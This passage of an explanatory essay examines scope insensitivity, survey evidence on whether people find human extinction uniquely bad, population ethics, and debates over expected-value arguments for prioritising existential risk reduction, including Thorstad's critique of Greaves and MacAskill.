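Calling this pattern an error requires a standard for how much concern is right. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues hold that, in most circumstances, "a life is a life". A refugee loses as much by dying in a camp of 250,000 as in a camp of 11,000, so saving 4,500 people should be worth the same in either. In a talk reported by the British magazine The Psychologist, Slovic allowed for another view, on which the harm of large losses grows faster than the number of deaths because they threaten the survival of a group or society. (Whether extinction is bad beyond the deaths it causes is a separate question.) On either view, concern should keep growing as deaths increase rather than level off.

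Willingness to pay may not measure concern, because people's budgets limit what they can pay. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds is paying 4 cents per bird, and at that rate would have to pay $8,000 to save 200,000, which many people could not afford. Budgets therefore explain why payments can't keep rising in proportion to the number of birds, but not why they hardly rise at all, since most people who can pay $80 could pay another $20.

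Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler kept participants' own budgets from limiting their answers by asking them to imagine being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each flood project. Participants allotted about £13,000 to save one person in Britain, £3,000 each for five people and £7 each for more than 10,000. The £100,000 limit keeps the last figure low, but saving five people at £13,000 each would have cost only £65,000, and hardly anyone spent the maximum.

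A better defence is that people answering such surveys are expressing an attitude. They may name a sum to show how much they care about wildlife, much as they might pick a number on a scale from "not at all" to "very much". If so, the bird study gives good reason not to use the answers in a damages claim, but it is poor evidence that anyone thinks 200,000 birds matter no more than 2,000. This defence does not apply to the students who sent planes to small camps more often than to large ones, because they were choosing whom to save.

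Each participant in the bird study saw only one of the three numbers. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the study with Desvousges and colleagues, later observed that this is a stricter test than people face in a shop, where they can compare the alternatives. Psychologists call judging one option at a time separate evaluation, and judging several together joint evaluation. People generally become more consistent in joint evaluation, as the students did when they ranked the three treatments. Moche and colleagues got a similar benefit from "unit asking". When they asked people what they would give to one child before asking what they would give to all 20, the average amount for the group rose from $47 to $90. This suggests that many people already believe that more lives matter more, but don't apply that belief when they have nothing to compare.

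Comparing one victim with a group can make people less generous. Small and colleagues describe an experiment by Kogut and Ritov in which people shown only a single child gave more than people shown only a group. People shown both gave similar amounts to each, but fewer donated and the average gift was smaller. Small and colleagues conclude that the bias is only an inconsistency, because without a correct value for a life, no one can say that people give too much to one victim or too little to many.

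That conclusion limits what scope insensitivity can show about existential risk. If every life counts equally, a disaster that would kill a thousand times as many people deserves a thousand times the weight, other things being equal. We can therefore rank the two disasters without putting a price on a life, but we can't work out from this alone how much to spend on preventing either.

People can rank risks soundly without feeling a thousand times more grief for a thousand times as many deaths. In *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, Slovic, Zionts and colleagues (2013) conclude that societies cannot rely on intuitive feelings to respond to genocide, and need laws and institutions based on reasoned analysis of their obligations. Officials who count lives can set a sensible budget even if they are numb to the totals. Anyone who blames numbing for a government's neglect of some catastrophe therefore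 needs evidence that officials' feelings determined the budget. The officials may instead have thought the catastrophe very unlikely or doubted that more money would help.

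## Is it a mistake to think extinction is not uniquely bad?

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent future generations from being born. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) separated these two losses with a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons*. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would rank these from best to worst in that order, but Parfit asked which difference is larger. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and near-extinction, but he thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was "very much greater".

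If only deaths matter, most people are right. Out of eight billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and their descendants could live on for a very long time. By Bostrom's conservative estimate, humanity's future could contain at least 10^16 lives of normal length, more than a million times as many as the first war would end. Parfit also cared about what future people might achieve. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, stresses Parfit's hopes for moral philosophy. Parfit thought religious assumptions had held it back and that it could advance further than any other subject. Coghlan adds science, art and the variety of human cultures to what would be lost.

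### What people say

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction on about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and left the catastrophe unspecified. They also lowered the deaths in the middle outcome to 80 per cent, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which of the two differences in badness was greater. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between the middle outcome and extinction.

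Different groups read different versions. One was about zebras, on the theory that people feel less for individual animals. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile and killed nobody. A third added a reminder to consider long-term consequences, with an explanation that humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its people but not from losing everyone. In the last, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

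| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People working to reduce existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit correctly predicted how the public would answer the plain question. In the British and American samples, every other version significantly raised the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, except the sterility version in the American sample, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

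These answers do not mean that people are indifferent to extinction. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called it bad, and the average answer on whether it needs to be prevented was 6.0 out of 7. The main question also recorded only which step people thought was larger, not by how much, so someone who thought the two steps almost equal counted the same as someone who thought the final step trivial.

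The size of the changes deserves some caution, partly because a reminder about the long term may also hint at the answer the researchers want. The version with the very good future simultaneously made the future longer and happier, guaranteed recovery, and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. In a talk on the results, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) called this a very strong manipulation and said a weaker one might persuade fewer people. The funders of Schubert and colleagues included the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which have an interest in the subject. However, the researchers registered their plans for the British and American experiments in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

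The last column of the table comes from only 71 people, all of whom had named existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers found them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. This way of thinking may have led them to choose the cause, or they may have learned it from others who had already chosen the cause.

### Later surveys

None of the larger later surveys has put Parfit's comparison to people in many countries. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked related questions in the United States and China. In both countries, roughly two thirds or more said that extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. Americans' strongest reasons for calling it bad included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future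 generations and the pain of those who would die.

People gave reducing the risk of extinction a higher priority when they did not have to compare it with other issues. When the question stood alone, 63 per cent of 185 Americans agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When 251 other Americans ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Participants also said how likely extinction this century would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China, far above their median estimates of the actual chance, 5 and 15 per cent.

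Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of one million people. This made the stakes of extinction easier to see, and the median probability of extinction that people required to make it a top priority fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent. Yet this group gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than the control group did. In another experiment, participants took a 10 to 15 minute lesson on expected value with practice questions. It did not change the probability they required or their priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent.

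If people ranked extinction low only because they had overlooked how much was at stake, the first experiment should have changed their priorities at least a little. They may instead want to help people who are suffering now, or doubt that anyone can find effective ways to reduce the risk. Coleman and colleagues did not examine either possibility closely.

Researchers have also studied how much people in different countries care about future generations. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) found, in studies of 8,775 people that included a replication in five countries, that appeals to responsibility can extend moral concern to people in the distant future. Hironuma and Kobayashi (2026) surveyed people in seven countries on twelve principles of fairness between generations. Concern for future generations is compatible with either answer to Parfit's question, because someone can care deeply about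 leaving a decent world to whoever lives in 2200 without thinking it would be bad if nobody were alive then.

### Forgetting, doubting or disagreeing

Some arithmetic shows what a person must believe to choose the step to near-extinction. In the version with 80 per cent deaths, that step kills 6.4 billion people and the final step kills 1.6 billion. Let N be the number of people who would live later if humanity recovered, and w the weight of one such life compared with a death today. Leaving aside births lost during the recovery, the final step is worse when

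1.6 billion + w × N > 6.4 billion,

or when w × N is more than 4.8 billion. If N is 10^16, a weight of one millionth is more than enough. Psychic numbing can make the final step feel smaller still, but the crux is whether future lives count at all. People who choose the step to near-extinction may have forgotten about N, or think that the future will be short or not worth having, or hold that w is zero.

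Forgetting clearly explains some of the answers. The reminder gave British participants no new facts, yet the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 50 per cent. In a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concluded that lay views on the subject may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have not thought much about it. People who scored higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This correlation fits the idea that reflection favours Parfit's answer, though it does not show that reflection caused the difference.

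Doubt about how good the future will be explains more of why people don't find extinction uniquely bad. Telling British participants that the future would be very good raised the share who found it uniquely bad by another 27 percentage points. In the preliminary survey, people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. On average, they expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, and Schubert mentioned another survey in which people expected it to be slightly worse.

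Mild pessimism doesn't justify the majority's answer, though. Suppose humanity faces a 5 per cent risk of extinction every century, which is the median American estimate for this century. It would last about 20 more centuries on average, and at today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, about 260 billion more people would be born. If their lives would be as good as ours and count as much, the final step is much worse. To defend the majority's answer, a pessimist has to think that most of those lives would hardly be worth living, or that humanity would not recover from the smaller catastrophe. Someone who expects no recovery could share all of Parfit's values and still disagree with him about the two wars, because near-extinction would lead to extinction anyway.

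Schubert thought it good news that pessimism explained some of the answers, because information might correct it. But informed people can also be pessimistic. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, argue that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them, so what people do for themselves and those close to them tends to harm others. A reader convinced by this has a reason for pessimism that reminders about the long term would not remove.

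Even with a very good future guaranteed, 23 per cent of the British participants and 33 per cent of the Americans chose the step to near-extinction. Some of them may have been thinking only of the victims. Others may believe that people who never exist lose nothing.

### Do people who never exist lose anything?

The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized this position: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." One argument for it begins with the person-affecting principle, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. A person who never exists cannot be worse off than she would have been, because there is no such person, so the absence of happy future people is not bad. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but only somewhat worse than a catastrophe that killed most of them.

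Lay people generally do not seem to share this view. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and then one extra person. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that the world was equally good, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. In another experiment, adding a happy person scored 5.64 when the world was empty and 4.74 when it already held ten billion people. But the extra person was as happy as possible. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45, close to the midpoint.

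So neutrality probably explains only a minority of the public's answers to Parfit's question. This is not evidence about whether neutrality is correct. In *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of these experiments, one of the researchers said that their aim was descriptive and that working out any moral implications would be a separate project, ideally led by philosophers.

Philosophers use examples to argue against neutrality. Most people think it bad to create someone whose life would be full of suffering, even though that person would not be worse off than before. A defender of neutrality can say that existence can harm people but cannot benefit them. Critics reply that the future will certainly contain some miserable lives, so if happy lives count for nothing, extinction might be desirable. Philosophers dispute whether this follows. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The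 Reversal Test*, add that it would be hard to deny that deliberately selecting embryos with severe genetic disorders is a bad idea. The resulting children might have lives worth living and would not otherwise have existed.

People who think that extra happy lives make the world better also face a problem, which Parfit set out in the same book. Population A is large and very happy. A+ adds a second group whose lives are worth living but less good, and which takes nothing from the first. On this view, A+ is better than A. In B, the second group has gained more than the first has lost, and everyone is equally happy. B seems better than A+, so it is also better than A, although it has twice as many people and they are all less happy than the people in A. Repeating the argument implies that the best outcome is Z, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit named this the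 Repugnant Conclusion. He pointed out that someone who claims only that A+ is not worse than A can resist this version of the argument, but he then built other versions that are harder to resist.

Parfit's judgement about the two wars does not depend entirely on counting extra lives either. Someone could accept that people who are never born lose nothing and still think the final step to extinction is worse, because it would end science, art and every unfinished human project. Coghlan attributes a different view to the philosopher R. M. Hare, that such achievements matter only because people want them.

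### The reversal test

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for an option because it is already in place. In one study that Bostrom and Ord cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with reliable service preferred to keep it, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group already had. In that group, 58 per cent preferred to keep their service and fewer than 6 per cent chose the reliable one.

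Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in moral arguments. If someone thinks it would be bad to raise some quantity, such as human intelligence, we can ask her whether it would be good to lower it. If she thinks that would also be bad, she believes the present level is a local optimum, meaning a small change either way makes things worse. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so she should explain why we happen to be at one. If she cannot, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

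She may have a good explanation. Evolution may have already produced the best level, the burdens of changing it may be too great, or the possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord also consider the reply that we have no general reason to create people with better lives. This reply restates the person-affecting view.

The same procedure applies to the length of humanity's future. Someone who expects humanity to last another 10,000 years, and thinks that both 5,000 and 20,000 would be worse, needs to explain why 10,000 is about right. The procedure also applies to population size. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* discusses evidence that people's preference for larger happy populations weakens as the numbers grow and may eventually reverse. Anyone who thinks that both four billion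 and sixteen billion people would be worse than eight billion needs to explain why, but crowding and scarce resources may be an explanation.

But a person who holds Narveson's view need not think that any particular length of future is best. To her, a longer future is neither better nor worse in itself, and a shorter one is worse only if it harms people who exist. She has not claimed that we are at a local optimum, so she doesn't have to explain why we would be at one.

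Bostrom and Ord's second procedure, the double reversal test, was meant to cover such replies. In their example, a poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy restores it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they originally were. People who would not add new poison to prevent this apparently think the higher level is better, or at least no worse. To apply the test to humanity's future, suppose that a new danger would cut that future from 10,000 years to 5,000, and that people build shelters that restore the lost 5,000. Then the danger passes, and humanity can expect 15,000 years. Hardly anyone would demolish the shelters, but even someone neutral about future lives would leave them standing, because demolition costs money and would eventually kill people who were relying on them.

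People who want humanity to continue could also be accused of status quo bias, since they may simply prefer what already exists. The empty-world experiment is some evidence against this, because participants thought it good to add a happy person to an empty world, but it concerned a single blissful life rather than a civilisation.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. Someone who thinks it would be bad for humanity to end next year and also bad for it to last a billion years is claiming only that the best length lies somewhere in between.

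## How do effective altruists use bias research to rank causes?

Effective altruists commonly compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and neglectedness is how little effort goes into it already. Written as ratios, the three multiply to give the good that an extra dollar does:

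good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, so the equation is true by definition and people can disagree only about the numbers. The table compares two invented diseases. The common one kills 500,000 people a year and receives $1 billion a year in spending. The rare one kills 50,000 and receives $10 million.

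| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: lives saved by solving 1% of the problem | 5,000 | 500 |
| Tractability: % of the problem solved by 1% more spending | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 0.1 | 10 |
| Lives saved by an extra $1 million | 100 | 500 |

The rare disease is a tenth as important and half as tractable, but it is a hundred times as neglected, so money does five times as much good there. This advantage shrinks as donors give more, because each further million increases the disease's funding by a smaller percentage.

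Bias research suggests that a cause may be neglected because donors make predictable errors and so leave good opportunities unfunded. But a cause may also be neglected because capable people tried it and gave up, in which case its tractability is low and it is not a good opportunity. Anyone who attributes neglect to bias therefore still has to estimate tractability separately.

### Why people give ineffectively

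The best evidence for predictable errors concerns charitable giving. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, contrast a $100 donation that can save someone from blindness caused by trachoma with the $50,000 cost of training a guide dog. Experts think the best global poverty charities do about 100 times as much good per dollar as typical ones, while laypeople guess 1.5 times. In a survey of 3,000 American donors, 33 per cent said they researched the charities they considered, and 9 per cent said they gave based on evidence of relative effectiveness.

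Some of the obstacles to effective giving are mistakes. Many donors think that a charity certain to save one life is more effective than one with a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 lives, although the second saves ten on average. Many also treat high administrative costs as a sign of waste, but research finds no such link.

Other obstacles are preferences. People favour causes that have touched their own lives, and they favour neighbours over foreigners, people over animals and the living over future generations. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020), in *The many obstacles to effective giving*, found that correcting donors' misconceptions made their giving more effective, but that some still chose charities they felt attached to and knew to be less effective. These donors are not mistaken about the facts, so calling them biased requires a moral standard they may not accept. Effective altruist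 funds paid for the work of Caviola and colleagues, who leave the moral question open.

They are less careful when they discuss extinction, and call people's intuitive thinking "irrationally myopic". They cite the experiments on Parfit's question, in which short-sightedness explains some of the answers but pessimism about the future explains others.

### Do feelings about near victims deserve less weight?

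The philosopher Peter Singer asked readers in 1972 to imagine a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to let the child die to avoid ruining one's clothes. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so rich people have a similar duty to save distant children when the sacrifice is small.

Most people feel that distance makes a moral difference to whether they should help someone. Peter Singer and the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene have both tried to debunk such feelings by explaining where they come from. Humans evolved in small groups, where they could help someone in front of them but not a stranger on another continent. They would therefore have evolved stronger feelings about nearby victims whether or not distance matters morally. If so, these feelings are not evidence that it does.

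Evolution probably also explains why people think suffering is bad and why they love their children, so a debunker who keeps those attitudes needs a reason that doesn't justify partiality equally well. The pond example raises another problem because it relies on a strong reaction to a nearby child. Someone who learns that evolution made this reaction unusually strong could conclude that she owes the nearby child less, much as people who learned about the identifiable victim effect gave less to Rokia. Debunking can show that two reactions are inconsistent, but deciding which one to change takes a further moral argument.

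Some arguments for choosing the more effective charity don't depend on evolution. Parfit imagined a man about to lose both arms. A stranger could save one arm or both, and either would require the same great sacrifice from her. Parfit thought she may be entitled to do nothing, but that it would be perverse to save only one. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, described a firefighter who has time to reach either a room with one child or a room with ten. These cases support choosing the more effective of two charities that do the same kind of good for strangers. They are less help in comparing a malaria charity with an opera house, or living people with people who may never exist.

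### The expected-value case for reducing existential risk

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the view that what we do now matters mainly for its effects on the far future, meaning roughly everything after the next hundred years. It compares the value of work on existential risk with that of insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

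Their main estimate is that at least 10^24 people will live in the future, on average across the possibilities. This figure depends on small chances that humanity settles space or creates conscious digital minds, so they also give a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted one of 10^14, which allows for neither. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and suppose $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. The spending would then cut the risk by one in 100,000 and, on the restricted estimate, save 10^14 ÷ 10^5, or a billion lives, which is 100 lives per $100. The table gives their results for three kinds of work.

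| Lives saved per $100 | Restricted estimate (10^14) | Low estimate (10^18) | Main estimate (10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the restricted estimate, bed nets save more lives per dollar than the asteroid and pandemic work, but fewer than AI safety. The AI figures are also the weakest, since, as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge, there is no hard quantitative evidence for them. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion of spending removed 0.001 per cent of that risk, the restricted estimate would give 0.001 lives per $100, far fewer than bed nets save. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable but accept that others will disagree.

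Greaves and MacAskill also consider that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without suspecting how much science would matter. They reply that people must act on the possibilities they can see, and can reserve some probability for the rest.

### Thorstad's three alleged errors

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that happy future lives add value and that expected value is the right guide. He argues that the usual calculations still go wrong in three ways.

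The first alleged error is to confuse cumulative risk with risk per century. Bostrom multiplied 10^16 future lives by a cut in risk of one millionth of one percentage point and got 100 million lives. For this to work, the cut must apply to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the next billion years. People today mostly affect the risk in their own century. If that risk is r in every century, humanity survives N centuries with probability

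(1 − r)^N.

A billion years is 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the existential risk per century, r, must be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put existential risk this century at about one in six, which is roughly 100,000 times higher.

In his comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord denied that Bostrom had made a mistake. He argued that there only has to be some chance that risk falls to one in a million for other reasons, even if the work Bostrom was valuing doesn't lower it that far, and he cited the nautilus family's survival for 500 million years. Ord is right that the dispute is about assumptions and not arithmetic, but Bostrom's result depends on this assumption, and he left it out of his calculation.

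Ignoring background risk is the second alleged error. Someone who prevents one catastrophe saves only the time until the next. If risk is r in every century, the expected number of further centuries is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

The table applies this to an Earth with 10 billion lives per century. The last column shows what Greaves and MacAskill's calculation for AI gives with the resulting number of lives.

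| Risk per century | Expected further centuries | Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for 10,000 centuries | 10,000 | 10^14 | 100 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 10^13 | 10 |
| 1% | 99 | 10^12 | 1 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 × 10^10 | 0.04 |

At 20 per cent, AI work goes from 4,000 times as effective as bed nets to less than twice as effective. Thorstad found a similar fall for biosecurity. In one published model, reducing biological risk costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If total risk is 20 per cent per century and the work brings a benefit only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

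For a settled Milky Way, Thorstad's adjusted figure is still 4 × 10^25 lives at 20 per cent risk per century, but it generously assumes that the galaxy is full from the start. Crossing the galaxy would take about 100,000 years even at the speed of light, and the chance of surviving that long at this level of risk is about one in 10^97.

Thorstad points out that people who want to make existential risk a priority usually argue that the risk is high, although a high and constant risk makes the future short. In his formulas, cutting this century's risk by c adds c/r centuries of human life, where r is the constant risk per century. If the work removes 1 per cent of all existential risk this century, c is 0.01 × r, so it adds a hundredth of a century's worth of lives, or 100 million, whatever r is. Showing that bias makes people underestimate the risk would therefore not raise the value of removing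 1 per cent of it.

This changes if risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. It would make the present century special, because humanity would be safe for a very long time if it survived this century. Ord argues similarly in *The Precipice* that humanity needs to bring risk down and then keep it down.

The third alleged error is to ignore population dynamics. Greaves and MacAskill's figures depend on how many people a planet or galaxy could support, but families in rich countries choose to have few children. Thorstad cites a projection in which women eventually average 1.66 births each and at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, several thousand times fewer than the restricted estimate. He doubts that high-fertility groups will reverse the decline, because children do not reliably copy their parents' family size.

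Thorstad also adjusted a model in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In the original, work on preventing extinction beats work on global health if extinction risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. When he assumed that settlers would spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, the threshold dropped to about 0.15 per cent.

Ord thought it was worse to assume that today's birth rates will continue for millions of years than to assume that populations will grow to fill the available space. Both assumptions are guesses about people whose lives we can hardly imagine. Ord also noted that including some chance of permanent decline would barely change the expected value. If there is a 90 per cent chance that only 30 billion more people are born and a 10 per cent chance that 10^14 are, the expected number is still about 10^13.

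The writer known as Bentham's Bulldog made this kind of reply to the whole paper in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (December 2025). He supposes a 10 per cent chance that humanity can reach a state of almost no risk, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, and a 10 per cent chance that, if we avert one catastrophe, nothing else destroys us before we get there. Together these reduce the value of averting the catastrophe by a factor of 100. He then gives a 0.01 per cent chance to a future with 10^52 happy people, which makes 10^48 expected lives. Dividing that by 100, or even by a billion, still leaves an enormous number.

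The reply succeeds against anyone who accepts the 10^48 figure, but he offers little evidence for the probabilities behind it. He adds that any chance of infinitely many happy lives makes the expected value infinite. A reader pointed out below the post that this argument applies equally to every other action, because each also has some chance of leading to infinite value. Another reader observed that the case for reducing risk now also depends on some technology being able to make humanity safe almost for ever, and that many people and funders will find this less attractive.

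### How much can a 1 per cent chance justify?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell had already stated the general principle. According to Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident in constant risk of 20 per cent per century, with 4 × 10^10 expected lives, and gives 1 per cent to a future with 10^14. The average is

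0.99 × 4 × 10^10 + 0.01 × 10^14 ≈ 10^12,

and almost all of it comes from the view that she thinks is probably wrong. Showing that the time of perils hypothesis is unlikely, or that the arguments for it are inconclusive, therefore doesn't defeat the case. Chappell allows two exceptions. An equally credible chance of something terrible could cancel the good outcome, and some claims deserve a probability so close to zero that the size of the stakes doesn't rescue them.

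Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, replied that people can invent such claims without limit. His example was the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He argued that nobody should give this a probability of 1 per cent, and that no one needs to invent a happy future to cancel it out. He then divided the time of perils hypothesis into four claims: that risk is now very high, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will stay low for perhaps a million years or longer. He thinks it far from obvious that all four together deserve a probability of 1 per cent, or even one in 100,000.

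Research on the conjunction fallacy gives Thorstad some support, since people overestimate the probability of detailed stories. However, the four claims are not independent. If humanity spreads to many star systems, a single disaster is much less likely to kill everyone, so this spread would both lower the risk and keep it low.

In an exchange with Chappell, a reader objected that believers in a vast future must give an absurdly low probability to extinction in, for example, the hundredth century. He withdrew the objection because risk could fall slowly, in proportion to 1/N in century N, and the expected length of the future would still be infinite. The mathematics is right, but the expected length grows very slowly as more centuries are counted. If the risk per century is 1/10, then 1/11, then 1/12 and so on, the expected future over the next billion years is only about 125 centuries, compared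 with 9 if risk stays at 10 per cent. A slow fall in risk therefore makes the expected future longer, but not astronomical unless the population also grows enormously.

Thorstad also objects that each appeal to a small chance lowers the estimated value of an intervention. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate makes AI work 4,000 times as good as bed nets. If AI work has value only if an additional claim is true, and that claim has a 1 per cent chance, the advantage falls to 40 times. Two such claims would make bed nets the better option, though on the main estimate it would take seven.

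Chappell replied in the comments that he was explaining how expected value works, not trying to persuade someone who thinks the probability is negligible. His logic is right, but the 1 per cent needs evidence, as Thorstad says. Their main disagreement is about how probable a lasting fall in risk is.

Even someone who settles on a probability may hesitate to act on it. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives on average, but almost certainly saves nobody. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer such gambles however small the probability.

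Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Imagine a series of gambles that starts with saving 1,000 lives for certain. Each later gamble is slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but would save vastly more people. If every step is an improvement, the last gamble is better than the first, even though its chance of success is minute. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must hold that, at some step, no number of extra lives could make up for a tiny drop in probability.

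Greaves and MacAskill doubt that governments face the problem of relying on tiny probabilities. They think it is reasonable to wear a seat belt to avoid a one in a million risk of death, and that $1 billion of AI work has a better chance than that of preventing a catastrophe. But a donor who gives $10,000 has a proportionally smaller chance, one in ten billion. Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a fixed threshold, and Thorstad lists proposed thresholds from about one in 100,000 down to 5 in 10^16. He warns that a case built on several doubtful claims could fall below even the lowest of these.

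Greaves and MacAskill also suspect that people's intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable. They cite Kahneman and Tversky, who wrote in their 1979 work on risky choices that people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight. This is a reason to distrust quick reactions to gambles on unlikely events, but it doesn't show that people are too reluctant to take them. Ord suggested that Thorstad would have done better to question expected value itself, because so much of the total comes from a few extreme possibilities.

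### Suspicious convergence

Effective altruists also use ideas about bias to check one another's rankings. In 2016 Gregory Lewis, a doctor in the movement, described an imaginary opera lover who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says they care more about human welfare, he replies that donating to the opera is the best way to promote that too. Lewis called this "surprising and suspicious convergence".

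It is statistically surprising for one charity to be best by two related measures. A charity that is best by one will probably be good by the other, but some rival will usually beat it. Similarly, tennis players with fast serves tend to win more, but the player with the fastest serve is rarely the best player, because many others serve almost as fast and some of them are better at everything else. The coincidence is also suspicious because a person who already loves the opera has a motive to find new reasons for supporting it.

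Lewis was criticizing effective altruists who came to believe that the far future matters most and then concluded that the poverty or animal charities they already supported were also the best way to improve it. He admitted that he had argued this way about poverty himself. Greaves and MacAskill use his point against the idea that bed nets might be best for the far future as well as the present.

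Suspected bias is a reason to check whether a person searched for the best option by the new measure or merely found something in favour of the old one, though a biased person can still be right. Lewis gave no examples of people who work on the far future, and thought his own bias might be one reason. One possible example is the argument that AI risk would deserve priority even if only people alive today mattered. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000, which saves 80,000 of today's eight billion people. That is 0.008 lives per $100, about a third of what bed nets achieve. The argument works if the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, so it depends on the probability much more than the longtermist case does. The convergence is also less surprising than the opera lover's, because extinction would kill everyone alive as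 well as preventing future lives.

### Where the money goes in 2026

The movement's largest funder supports several causes. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, directed over $1 billion that year, an increase of more than 50 per cent, according to Berger (2026) in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. More than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, its main backer. Its areas include global health, farm animal welfare, economic growth, AI safety and biosecurity. The largest grant it has announced, made jointly with the charity evaluator GiveWell, was $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

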